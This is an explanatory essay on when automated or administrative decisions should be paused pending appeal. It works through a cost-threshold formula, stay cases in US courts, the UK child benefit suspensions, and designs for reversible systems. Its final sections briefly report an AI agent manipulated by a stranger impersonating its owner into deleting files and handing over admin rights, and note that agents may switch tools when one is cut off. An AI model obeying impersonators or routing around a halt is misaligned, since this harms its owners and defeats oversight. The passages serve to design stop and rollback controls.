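If the judge refuses the pause, there is a chance *q* that the decision was wrong, so the expected harm is *qE*. If the judge grants it, there is a chance 1 − *q* that the decision was right, so the expected harm is (1 − *q*)*D*. A pause does less expected harm when

*qE* > (1 − *q*)*D*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *qE* > *D* − *qD*. Adding *qD* to both sides gives *q*(*D* + *E*) > *D*, and therefore

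*q* > *D* / (*D* + *E*)

The right-hand side is the threshold that the appeal's chance of success has to pass. The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 10% if wrongful execution does nine times as much harm as delay.

Only harm that a later ruling cannot repair belongs in *E* and *D*. In the stapler case, the distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond, which reduced the irreparable harm to the manufacturer.

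*Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987), a hostile account of the formula, reproduces Leubsdorf's example. A man on welfare claims another $20 a month, which would let him buy food in bulk and get $32 more of it each month. The case will take five months, so he would lose $160 if wrongly refused the money, and the agency would lose $100 if wrongly made to pay. Neither could recover the loss. The judge thinks the man has a 40% chance of winning. Refusing him the money has an expected cost of $64 (40% of $160), and paying him has an expected cost of $60 (60% of $100), so the judge should order the payments even though the man will probably lose the case.

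### The 900-euro benefit

The figures in this case and the next are invented. Suppose the woman's appeal takes two months. If the office stops paying and the wages turn out to be somebody else's, she will get her arrears, but by then her landlord will have evicted her. Put the cost of the eviction at 5,000 euros, for moving, temporary housing and a higher rent. If the office keeps paying and turns out to be right, it will have paid her 1,800 euros too much. Suppose it never recovers 70% of that, or 1,260 euros. The threshold is

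1,260 / (1,260 + 5,000) ≈ 0.20

A judge should restore her payments if her appeal has more than about a 20% chance of success. In the earlier example of an office where only about 15% of flags are right, the average claimant who contests a flag would easily pass that test.

If her appeal has a 40% chance of success, the expected cost is 2,000 euros if the judge refuses the pause and 756 euros if the judge grants it. A judge who required the appeal to be more likely than not to succeed would refuse the pause, even though refusing has more than twice the expected cost.

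The office might argue that these figures favour her. If the eviction cost half as much and the office stood to lose twice as much, the threshold would rise to 50%. She would still deserve a pause if the wage record had a different social security number and her chance of winning were 80%. But if she had enough savings to pay the rent, and waiting would cost her only 100 euros, the threshold would be 93%.

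### The blocked bank transfer

A customer tries to send 10,000 euros to someone he has never paid. The bank's software suspects a scam and blocks the transfer, and he objects. Pausing the block means releasing the money while the bank considers his objection.

If the transfer is genuine, the block costs him 200 euros in late fees and lost time. If it is a scam and the bank releases the money, he loses all 10,000 euros. The threshold is

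10,000 / (10,000 + 200) ≈ 0.98

The bank should release the money only if the transfer is more than 98% likely to be genuine. The customer's confidence isn't enough, because people who fall for scams usually believe the payee is honest. A call to the payee on a number the bank found independently might be enough.

The threshold is this high only while the block does him little harm. If a longer block would make him lose the purchase of a flat and cost him 15,000 euros, the threshold would fall to 40%. The bank therefore has good reason to block the money first and to finish checking before his deadline.

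### How the length of the appeal changes the answer

Urgency enters the formula because both harms depend on how long the appeal takes. In the simplest case they grow at steady rates, so that *E* = *et* and *D* = *dt* after *t* months. The threshold is then *d* / (*d* + *e*), however long the appeal takes. But the expected harm doubles when the wait doubles, even if the judge makes the better choice.

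In real cases, harm often increases suddenly. For example, a claimant may get through the first month on borrowed money and lose her home in the second. The table uses invented figures for a claimant with a 40% chance of success.

| Length of appeal | *E* | *D* | Threshold | Expected harm without a pause | Expected harm with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 euros | 630 euros | 56% | 200 euros | 378 euros |
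| 2 months | 5,000 euros | 1,260 euros | 20% | 2,000 euros | 756 euros |
| 4 months | 8,000 euros | 2,520 euros | 24% | 3,200 euros | 1,512 euros |

With a four-month wait, the judge should grant the pause, at an expected harm of 1,512 euros. If a more careful first assessment could split such claimants into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of success and one with 10%, the judge would pause the decision for the first group and refuse a pause for the second. The average expected harm would then fall to 778 euros.

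Hearing the appeal within a month would reduce the expected harm more. Even with the cruder estimate and no pause, the expected harm would be only 200 euros. On these figures, an office with money for one improvement should spend it on faster hearings. The gain would shrink if rushed reviewers made more mistakes in their final rulings.

### How automatic pauses attract weak appeals

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but the rule on pauses can change it. Suppose 200 people appeal when they have to ask for a pause, and half of them win. The office then makes the pause automatic, which attracts another 300 people who each have a 5% chance. The average chance of success falls from 50% to 23%, just above the threshold in the 900-euro case. If 600 such people joined instead, the average would fall to 16%, and pausing every case would do more expected harm than pausing none. The extra appeals would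 also lengthen the queue, which would make delay more valuable and attract more such appeals.

American judges are arguing over whether this has happened in immigration cases. Since 2019 the Ninth Circuit has automatically paused the removal of anyone who appeals and asks for a stay. In October 2025 three of its judges ruled that other judges must review such requests earlier. In *Rojas-Espinoza v. Bondi* (Murguia and VanDyke, 2026), the court cancelled that ruling and agreed to rehear the case. Chief Judge Murguia issued the order, and VanDyke dissented.

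VanDyke argued that people with hopeless cases appeal because the court gives them "more time". By the court's best estimate, it denies relief in over 90% of cases where the government opposes a stay. The family from Peru in this case filed a two-page request and remained in the country for ten months before any judge considered it.

Most of these appeals fail, but we can't conclude from the 90% figure that the automatic pause caused people to file them, since VanDyke gave no comparison with the years before 2019. Even with a 10% chance of success, a pause is the better choice if wrongful removal does more than nine times the harm of delay. That is plausible for someone who faces persecution, but much less so for someone who would be safe at home. A report from NYU Law found that many immigrants who won their appeals after removal were stranded abroad, so courts that assume people can return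 after winning will set *E* too low.

VanDyke's criticism of the ten-month wait is harder to answer. Reviewing each request early would remove most of the benefit of filing a hopeless appeal.

Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, would change the formula to reflect such incentives by counting what each side wrongly gains from a mistaken ruling as well as what the other side loses. In the 900-euro case, the woman would wrongly keep 1,260 euros if she lost after a pause. Adding that to *D* raises the threshold from 20% to 34%, assuming the office gains nothing lasting from a wrongful stop. Although this appears to count the same money twice, Lichtman argues that undeserved gains do separate damage because they encourage people to litigate doubtful cases. That is a good reason to count them when a company delays a large fine, but a weaker one when a claimant spends the money on food.

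### Objections to the formula

Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, asked why the court needed a formula if it added nothing to the existing four-part test. The majority had not put a number on any of its own variables. Swygert predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators" and that trial judges would lose the discretion that interim relief requires. Posner had denied that the formula put judges in a "quantitative straitjacket".

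Swygert's reasoning was closer to Posner's than his tone suggests. He thought the distributor's harm was at most equal to the manufacturer's, because the order could push the manufacturer into bankruptcy. He applied an earlier ruling of the same court and concluded that the distributor had to show it would probably win. The formula gives the same answer, since equal harms produce a threshold of 50%. The judges disagreed about how bad each harm was, which the formula cannot determine.

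Mullenix illustrated the complaint about false precision with Leubsdorf's example, in which lowering the man's chance from 40% to 38% reverses the result, although no judge can tell those two chances apart. She also described a judge in a takeover case who applied the formula but would say only that the plaintiff's chance was a "long shot". But at 38% the expected losses are $60.80 and $62, so choosing the wrong side adds only $1.20 to the expected loss. The choice therefore matters little near the threshold, provided the judge has estimated the harms correctly.

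That condition is serious, because nobody can say what a home is worth to the person who loses it. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, quotes the legal scholar Douglas Laycock's criticism that each variable covers a range of possible developments and cannot be a single number. Laycock preferred categories, such as a strong or weak case and severe or slight harm.

A judge can often avoid putting a figure on the harm by calculating how large it must be to justify a pause. If the woman has a 40% chance of winning her appeal and the office stands to lose 1,260 euros, a pause is the better choice whenever the harm to her exceeds 1,890 euros. The judge then only has to decide whether eviction is worse than losing 1,890 euros, which is much easier than valuing the eviction exactly.

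Some rights should not be weighed at all. If enough money were at stake, the formula would allow a government to remove someone to a country where he faced torture. The European Court of Human Rights prevents this by requiring an automatic pause in such cases, which in effect sets the threshold for a pause close to zero.

Brooks (2023) objects that weighing harms can let courts put their own policy views in place of the law. He imagines judges who are unsure whether a US rule requiring vaccination or testing is lawful, so they decide on the consequences instead. The rule would depend on a policy assessment for months, and then on the wording of a statute once the final judgment came. The formula does include the law, because a plainly unlawful measure has a *q* close to 1. But when the law is unclear, the judge's view of the consequences will often decide the request, which is more troubling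 for a national health policy than for one claimant's rent.

Estimates of *q* can also be poor. Bray warns that early predictions rest on incomplete evidence, and that judges who have announced a prediction tend to stick to it. He would have courts use the merits mainly to reject requests that raise no serious question, and revisit their orders as they learn more.

The Peruvian family's case shows how much an estimate can change. The Ninth Circuit refused them a stay in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Judges Tussle Over Pauses for Deportation Orders* (2026). *9th Circ. Grants Family Stay On Removal Amid Policy Conflict* (Setty, 2026) reports that the court granted one in June, after further written and oral argument made clear that they should have it. An opinion in the court's *Rojas-Espinoza v. Blanche* (2026) warned that ruling on "hastily prepared letter briefs"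 could send people with good claims into danger.

Poor estimates do less damage when the threshold is low. In the 900-euro case, the judge only has to decide whether the woman's chance is above 20%, not whether it is 35% or 60%. In the bank's case, nobody can tell 97% from 99% at first sight, so the bank should verify the payment instead of arguing about probabilities.

In *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, Brooks and Schwartz propose that courts grant an injunction to any plaintiff with some claim who posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. This largely avoids estimating *q*. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, defends looking at the merits and the irreparable harm. His argument is stronger for benefit claimants, because a woman who has just lost her only income cannot post a bond.

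The basic formula covers only the two parties' losses, but other people may suffer too. Posner added their losses to whichever side they fall on. If the eviction would also do 3,000 euros of harm to the woman's child, the threshold drops from 20% to about 14%. In practice, such losses are hard to find out about. Bray notes that courts tend to overlook people outside the case because the parties write the arguments, so a judge should ask who else depends on the payment.

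### Where a fixed rule is better

The formula is most useful to an office that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and keeps good records. The office can look up how often appeals succeed and how much overpaid money it recovers, then set a default for each type of decision. A single judge is better off using the formula to check their intuition. It can show, for instance, that execution should pause even when the claimant will probably lose.

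A fixed rule is better when the possible harm is catastrophic, or when a program makes thousands of decisions at once and nobody has time to estimate the factors in each case. It is also safer when the decision-maker would supply all the numbers. For example, an office that records every overpayment but no evictions will produce a precise *D* and an *E* close to zero.

Fixed rules also lead to errors. If every subsistence benefit continued during an appeal, some people with savings and weak cases would receive money they should not have. *Justice on the Fly* (Marouf, Kagan and Gill, 2014) examined how American courts handle stays of removal. It drew on 1,646 cases, according to Walker's *Does the Legal Standard Matter?* It found that the legal test affects how accurately courts pick the cases that deserve a stay, but that no test avoids errors, so courts must choose which kind to risk. For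 a subsistence benefit, the 20% threshold suggests risking overpayment, at least until a person has read the claimant's objection.

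## Partial, conditional and system-wide pauses

The formula compares full execution with a full pause, but most decisions allow an intermediate measure, which can remove most of the harm to one side while adding little for the other.

| Measure | Example | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced payment | An office pays part of a benefit during the appeal | The claimant's rent and some of the office's money | She may need the rest for food |
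| Payment subject to recovery | The office pays in full, and the claimant must repay if she loses | Her whole income and the office's legal claim | The claim is worth little if she has no money |
| Security or bond | A company deposits the amount of a disputed fine | The authority, if the company goes bankrupt | Most individuals can't raise the deposit |
| Restricted account functions | A marketplace lets a seller ship orders but holds the proceeds | Buyers who may need refunds, and the seller's reputation | A seller without cash can't restock |
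| Short freeze with a fast hearing | A bank blocks a transfer for a day and phones the payee | Money that the bank could not get back | The freeze becomes a refusal if the hearing is late |
| Reversible steps only | An office records a debt but does not seize a tax refund | The chance to restore the earlier position | A step may be reversible only on paper |

The right measure depends on the risk. If a platform suspects a driver of taking detours to raise fares, it can cap each fare at the original estimate and let him keep working. A fare cap would not protect passengers from a driver accused of assault, but the platform might let him deliver parcels until someone has heard his side.

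### Two measures in the 900-euro case

Under the same assumptions as before, the appeal lasts two months, the woman has a 40% chance of winning, and the office never recovers 70% of what it overpays. A judge orders the office to pay her 600 euros a month instead of 900, which covers her rent of 550 euros and prevents the eviction.

If she loses, the office will have overpaid 1,200 euros instead of 1,800, and its lasting loss will be 840 euros instead of 1,260. Its expected loss falls from 756 euros to 504, a gain of 252. But if she is right, she has to live on 300 euros a month less than she is owed, which does her some lasting harm *h*. The reduced payment is better than the full one if 0.4 × *h* is less than 252 euros, which means *h* is below 630 euros. *h* is likely to be that low if her sister can lend her the difference, but not if she has to stop buying medicine.

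A short freeze could avoid the loss on both sides. Suppose the program flags her on the 20th and her next payment is due on the 1st. The office freezes that payment, phones her the next day and gives an official five working days to compare the social security numbers. If the numbers differ, the 900 euros arrive on time. If nobody has decided by the 1st, the office pays anyway. Otherwise, a slow office could turn every freeze into a stop. This works when an official can settle the question by checking one document. A dispute about cash earnings would take longer, so the reduced payment would suit it better.

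### When one appeal should pause decisions about everyone

Restoring one woman's payment leaves the program running. A wider pause makes sense when the fault in her case probably affects other people's cases too. The clearest sign is a legal fault that does not depend on the individual, such as the lack of a legal power to automate the decision. Another is a recent change to the program, its data or the checks around it. Errors may also cluster among people who have something in common, such as having a common surname or often crossing a border.

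A high success rate on appeal is weaker evidence, since appellants are not typical, but officials can follow it up by checking a random sample of files. If 30 of 50 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to justify stopping.

The decision-maker can order a wider pause faster than anyone else, and does not have to wait for proof that it broke the law. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can temporarily limit or ban the use of personal data. Courts can also intervene, though their powers vary. A tribunal hearing one benefit appeal usually cannot order a pause beyond that case.

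A wider pause can still be partial. The office can stop making new decisions, hold back those it has not yet executed, or restore payments it has already stopped. It can also limit the pause to the group that the fault affects.

### Universal injunctions in the United States

American federal judges used to block some government policies for everyone, including people who had not sued. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted these universal injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the country. Six justices held that the Judiciary Act of 1789 does not authorise injunctions broader than necessary to give complete relief to the people who sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). The justices did not decide in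 that case whether the order was lawful.

An injunction that protects one mother's child gives her all the relief she needs, and extending it to everyone else "would not render her relief any more complete", according to the judgment quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2025). By the same reasoning, a federal court could restore one claimant's benefit but would seldom have grounds to stop an anti-fraud program for everyone.

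The Supreme Court partially paused the injunctions, suspending them only where they were too broad. It also let agencies prepare and publish guidance on how they would apply the citizenship order. Agencies can reverse guidance, but refusing a child citizenship has immediate effects.

Three routes to wider relief remain:

- **Class actions.** A court can protect a whole group if the case meets the requirements for a class. The plaintiffs in *CASA* amended their complaint to bring a class action and won a preliminary injunction for the class.
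- **The Administrative Procedure Act.** Courts can postpone an agency's action under section 705 while they review it, and set it aside under section 706. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) explains that district courts can still do both for everyone.
- **Complete relief.** A broad injunction is still possible if nothing narrower would fully protect the plaintiff. States may find this easier to show than individuals.

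The second route may not last. The Supreme Court has never settled whether "set aside" means cancelling a rule for everyone, and the administration has asked it to decide, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the five months before *CASA* and 16 in the year after it. The ruling probably explains part of the fall, but the president also issued fewer executive orders. Of the 34 earlier injunctions, 14 were still in force a year later.

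Supporters of universal injunctions argue that people who cannot afford to sue should not have to live under an unlawful policy. Justice Jackson warned in her dissent that the burden would fall disproportionately on "the poor, the uneducated, and the unpopular". A government that loses only individual cases can also accept those losses, avoid an appeal that might end the policy, and keep applying it to everyone else, much as happened with Robodebt.

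Opponents object that universal injunctions let challengers avoid the requirements for class actions and force courts to rule quickly on a thin record. Some also think it helps if several courts consider a question before the Supreme Court does. Broad orders also create uncertainty, because a program may stop and restart as the case moves between courts. In 2026, for example, the Supreme Court allowed the government to reinstate an upgraded citizenship database before the midterm elections, as Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database* reports.

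For automated decisions, supporters of a system-wide pause have the better argument when a program applies the same faulty rule to everyone. Courts would learn little from a hundred separate lawsuits that they had not learned from the first, and most affected people would never sue. If the errors depend on individual facts, though, a system-wide pause mainly delays correct decisions, and a quick check of each file would do more good.

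### The UK child benefit suspensions

HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. To find them, it had the Home Office (the interior ministry) match claimants against airline passenger data. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated the results in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

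In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and flagged those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked tax records and removed people who still had a job in the UK, about 12% of the matches. HMRC stopped the other 3,656 payments immediately and asked for evidence of residence. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible.

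When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, so it used temporary staff. It considered the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC also sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office data now covered absences over five years instead of one, which HMRC did not notice at first.

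By the end of October, HMRC had stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. The travel data recorded intended journeys, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have emigrated. The data covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. Residents of Northern Ireland had the same problem if they flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, published by The Detail, says that reporting by The Detail and the Guardian exposed the faulty records.

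HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making because staff suspended the payments manually. The suspensions still fit the wider definition used here, because staff acted on a data match without the main check meant to catch its errors.

Claimants' calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,486 in the week of 6 October. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, yet it opened about 9,800 enquiries, around 40% of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October. If the error rate in those cases was the same as in the rest, halting new suspensions on 13 October would have spared about 6,000 eligible families.

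HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It ran a simpler employment check on the suspended cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, and HMRC gave people four more weeks to respond. By mid-November it had completed 76% of the cases it eventually found eligible, and by the end of December it had completed 93%. It could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average.

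### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC's chief executive gave the latest official figures in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 2 September 2026 (Marks, 2026). By 27 July, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases, confirming about 14,400 claimants as eligible and finding 9,300 ineligible. About 100 cases were still open. So roughly 61% of the suspensions in closed cases affected people who were entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland the figure was 90% (744 of 826), a cluster that suggests a shared fault.

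In January 2026, by contrast, HMRC had found just under 5% of the suspended claimants non-compliant, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, but many people who had left the country did not reply at all, so their cases took longer to close. HMRC had also made recording errors, which it corrected in March, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

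The final figures are not exact either. HMRC may have accepted some ineligible people by phone, and some of the 9,300 may have been eligible parents who never answered the letters.

| Stage | Order of steps | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Check employment; stop payment and ask for evidence; decide | 61% of enquiries |
| First rollout, August to October 2025 | Stop payment and ask for evidence; check employment later; decide | 39% of closed cases |
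| Since March 2026 | Check employment; ask for evidence; stop payment if there is no reply within a month; allow another month; decide | Almost half of about 650 closed cases |

HMRC restarted with 50 new enquiries a week. It now also uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. By late July 2026 it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries. The share found ineligible may rise as HMRC closes the slower cases, as it did the first time.

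Asking families for a reply before stopping their payments would have cost HMRC little in 2025. At the 2026 rate of £27.05 a week for one child, paying the 9,300 ineligible families for four more weeks would have cost about £1 million, some of it recoverable. The cost would be higher for families with more children, but still small compared with the £60 million that HMRC says the first rollout saved. The 14,400 eligible families would have had a month to reply before losing any money.

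### When a pause ends

If the appeal succeeds, the decision-maker owes whatever it withheld, including the missing part of a reduced payment. Arrears do not cover late fees or loan interest, so an office should ask about those costs when it restores the money. HMRC backdated its payments and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had fared, but families who had just spent weeks proving where they lived may not have wanted to make another claim.

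A pause can leave the claimant in debt if the appeal fails. Suppose the woman in the 900-euro case receives full payments during a four-month appeal and then loses her whole entitlement. She owes 3,600 euros just as her income stops, and the office cannot deduct the debt from future benefits. If the office demands the full amount at once, she may face the eviction that the pause was meant to prevent. At 100 euros a month, she would need three years to repay it.

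The office should therefore explain the risk when the pause begins and let her choose a smaller payment or none. A reduced payment of 600 euros would have left her with a debt of 2,400 euros. After the ruling, the office can set instalments according to her income and write off what she cannot repay without hardship. Medicaid patients face a similar choice about keeping their care during an appeal.

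But if it wrote off every such debt, even a hopeless appeal would guarantee four months of free income. It can reduce the incentive to file such appeals by reserving write-offs for people who appealed in good faith and requiring repayment from those who lied. It should also bear the cost of its own delays. If it promised an answer in two months and took six, it could recover only the first two months' payments, which would reduce a debt of 5,400 euros to 1,800.

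A system-wide pause can create debts for people who did not ask for the pause. If HMRC had restored all 23,794 payments at once, the 9,300 ineligible families would have kept receiving money they might later have to repay. An authority that orders such a pause should write to everyone it covers, say that the payments are provisional and offer a simple way to decline them. It should also end the pause in stages, because stopping thousands of payments on the same night would bring back the surge of calls and appeals that made the pause necessary.

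## Building systems whose decisions can be paused and undone

An order to pause a decision achieves little if the decision has already taken effect, other systems have copied it, or nobody can restore the earlier state. Whether a pause works therefore depends largely on how the decision-maker built its systems before the appeal.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for fully undoing an action by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as email and databases:

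1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever wants to undo the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

The same requirements apply when a company closes an account.

### One account closure in seven systems

Suppose that on Monday a marketplace's fraud software closes the account of a man who sells repaired phones, after several buyers report counterfeit parts. He appeals, and on Wednesday a reviewer puts the closure on hold.

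| System | Effect of the closure | What the hold must do | What he may not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Locks him out | Let him in | Two days of access |
| Payouts | Freezes 4,200 euros | Release the money or set a deadline | Late fees on his own bills |
| Listings | Removes 60 phones from search | Restore them | His place in the search results |
| Orders | Cancels 15 sales and refunds the buyers | Prevent further cancellations | Buyers who went elsewhere |
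| Shared fraud list | Reports him to other marketplaces | Mark the entry as disputed and tell every recipient | Accounts that others have refused him |
| Archive | Schedules his records for deletion after 30 days | Cancel the deletion | Everything, if the hold comes too late |
| Training data | Labels him a fraudster for the next model | Remove the label | Its effect on a model already trained |

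If the reviewer restores only the login, the seller's shop will still have no phones listed. Nobody can undo the cancelled sales, because the buyers have their money back and may have spent it. The marketplace can't correct the shared fraud list alone, because other companies hold copies. After 30 days, the marketplace can't restore the account.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that a model may stay in use after its training data is destroyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission therefore ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete both its users' face data and the models it had developed with their biometric data. The agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, since outsiders can't easily confirm that a model has been deleted.

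Under EU data protection law, a controller that corrects, deletes or restricts personal data must normally tell everyone it sent the data to. This duty concerns only the data, so it would not make another marketplace reverse a refusal.

### Delaying the steps that are hardest to undo

The simplest protection is a gap between decision and execution, which should be longer when the harm is harder to repair. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into those that software can fully reverse, those that a second action can partly make up for, and those that nobody can undo, such as deleting an account's archives. It adds that an interface offering to undo a series of steps should clearly mark any effects it cannot reverse.

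The marketplace could hide the suspect listings immediately, hold payouts for five days and close the account only after a week's notice. It should keep the archive at least until the appeal period ends. Under the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain, so deleting it after 30 days could destroy the evidence and the account while the seller still had a right to object.

A rough calculation can set the length of the notice. Suppose one planned closure in ten is wrong, a wrong closure costs the seller 2,000 euros, and a week's notice lets the marketplace catch half of the wrong ones. Notice then saves an average of 100 euros per planned closure, so it is worth giving if each dishonest seller does less than about 111 euros of damage in the extra week. The damage is more likely to stay below that level if the marketplace holds payouts, because it can use the money to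 refund cheated buyers, but honest sellers also have to go without their payouts.

Other designs delay the decision before any refusal. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that checks each hiring decision for bias and can send a flagged rejection to a person before it becomes final. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, applies a stricter rule to humanitarian aid. Software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. The software passed its planned tests on an artificial population, but Nowak has not yet trained it on real data.

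Before allowing a step, designers can also ask how they would reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) presents a system that works out the recovery steps in advance, so that a person can inspect them before approving an action. In the seller's case, a person inspecting those steps would have seen that nobody at the marketplace could withdraw the report to the shared fraud list.

### Keeping a record of the decision

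By the time someone reviews the closure two months later, the marketplace may have replaced its model and corrected the buyers' reports. Running the case again would then test a different decision. The marketplace should save the data as it stood on Monday, the model version, the rule and threshold, the name of anyone who approved the closure, and a list of every system that received it. A reviewer needs all of this to rerun the case with a disputed fact corrected.

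Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a reader should be able to explain a decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it, using only the record and the items it cites. Brandes turned this standard into ten questions and applied them to the format platforms use to report moderation decisions to the EU's public database. The format covers four of the questions fully, two partly and four not at all. The four it leaves out include whether anyone could derive the decision again and how to challenge it.

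Brandes also drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and only two addressed any of the four missing questions in their free text. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so there was no independent human coder. Users may have received more information than the database contains, since the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell them how to seek redress.

A complete record can still be false, and none of Brandes's automatic checks could detect that. At least one copy should therefore be inaccessible to the system and the staff who run it. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

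### Sending the hold and ending it

A hold has to reach every system in the table. The marketplace can give each closure a reference number, log who receives it and send any hold to the same recipients. Each recipient should confirm that it has stopped acting on the closure, and a person should follow up with those that don't reply. Contracts have to require partners to stop and confirm, because the reviewer has no control over another company's database.

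Recipients must also check who sent the hold. Perez cites an AI agent that deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A real counterfeiter would have good reason to send the marketplace's partners a forged hold.

Restoring the earlier state can do damage too. If the marketplace reloaded Monday's backup on Wednesday, it would erase Tuesday's refunds from its records and might pay some buyers twice. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files that an agent had edited. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved the later work if the changes were in separate paragraphs, and the program left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. The researchers chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results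 don't show how often recovery fails in practice.

The rule for resuming should specify who can end the hold, what that person must find, and the deadline. If the seller loses the appeal, someone should check the closure against current facts before carrying it out, because buyers may have withdrawn their reports. If the seller wins, the marketplace must cancel the closure in every system, or a partner's system may execute it when the hold expires.

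Someone senior has to be responsible for these rules. HMRC's internal auditors found that nobody had overall responsibility for the child benefit scheme and that it was unclear who had to approve major changes (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*). This helps explain how staff could move the employment check to the end of the process without a risk assessment.

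### The Right-to-Act proposal

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a check between an automated decision and its execution. Under this "Right-to-Act" protocol, the decision-maker lists the conditions that a type of decision must meet, such as sufficient evidence or proportionality. The system may act only if every condition holds. Otherwise it must defer the decision, escalate it to a person or request more information. Strength on one condition cannot make up for failure on another, whereas a judge deciding whether to pause execution may let a strong factor offset a weak one.

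Lavi gives the example of a platform whose AI system proposes to disable an account immediately. The account has attracted repeated automated flags, resembles known abuse and has a suspicious history, and the model is highly confident. An ordinary scoring system would add up these signals and disable the account. Under Right-to-Act, the platform must also verify the context first, because a hijacked device or a coordinated campaign of false reports could produce the same signals. If it has not done so, the account stays open while a person reviews the case or the system requests information.

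Lavi proves that a scoring system cannot guarantee this result if strong signals can make up for a missing condition. Suppose five signals, including verified context, are worth up to 20 points each, and the platform disables accounts at 75 points. An account can then score 80 and be disabled without any verified context. Raising the threshold to 85 would prevent this, but only by making all five signals required.

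The proof is sound, but it concerns only logic. The account is a made-up example, Lavi did not test the protocol on real decisions, and the paper leaves open how to choose and calibrate the conditions. A platform could defeat the protocol's purpose by letting the model that flagged the account also declare the context verified. The protocol also needs people to answer the escalations. If a platform proposed 10,000 suspensions a day and 20% failed a condition, reviewing those cases for ten minutes each would take about 42 full-time staff. With 20 staff, the backlog would grow by more than 1,000 cases a day, and abusive accounts would stay open in the meantime. Every deferral therefore needs a deadline and a stated outcome if the deadline is missed.

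Waghmare and Sufi tested a related check, which requests a person's approval before risky actions, on recordings of 2,158 agent runs, some of which included attacks. The check would have requested approval before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have caught 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the check would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Because these were recordings, the study can't show whether people would have refused the harmful requests or approved them out of habit.

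### Stopping agents that act in many places

An AI agent could carry out the seller's closure by itself, cancelling orders, freezing money and writing to other marketplaces. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Halting the model prevents new instructions, but other systems may still carry out those it has already issued. The agent may also try another tool if one is cut off.

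None of these measures recalls a message or a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that developers can always roll back an agent's accumulated information but can only partly undo its effects on the outside world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as the most demanding way to interrupt an agent, because it requires saved checkpoints and an action to counter each completed step. Such tools are still rare; *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

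Perez also investigated how often anything stops an AI system that causes harm. The source was the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded 1,400 incidents independently. Perez fixed the questions beforehand, settled disagreements under written rules, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. Of the 1,213 that remained, 972, or about 80%, involved no stop. The other 241 ended in these ways:

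| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
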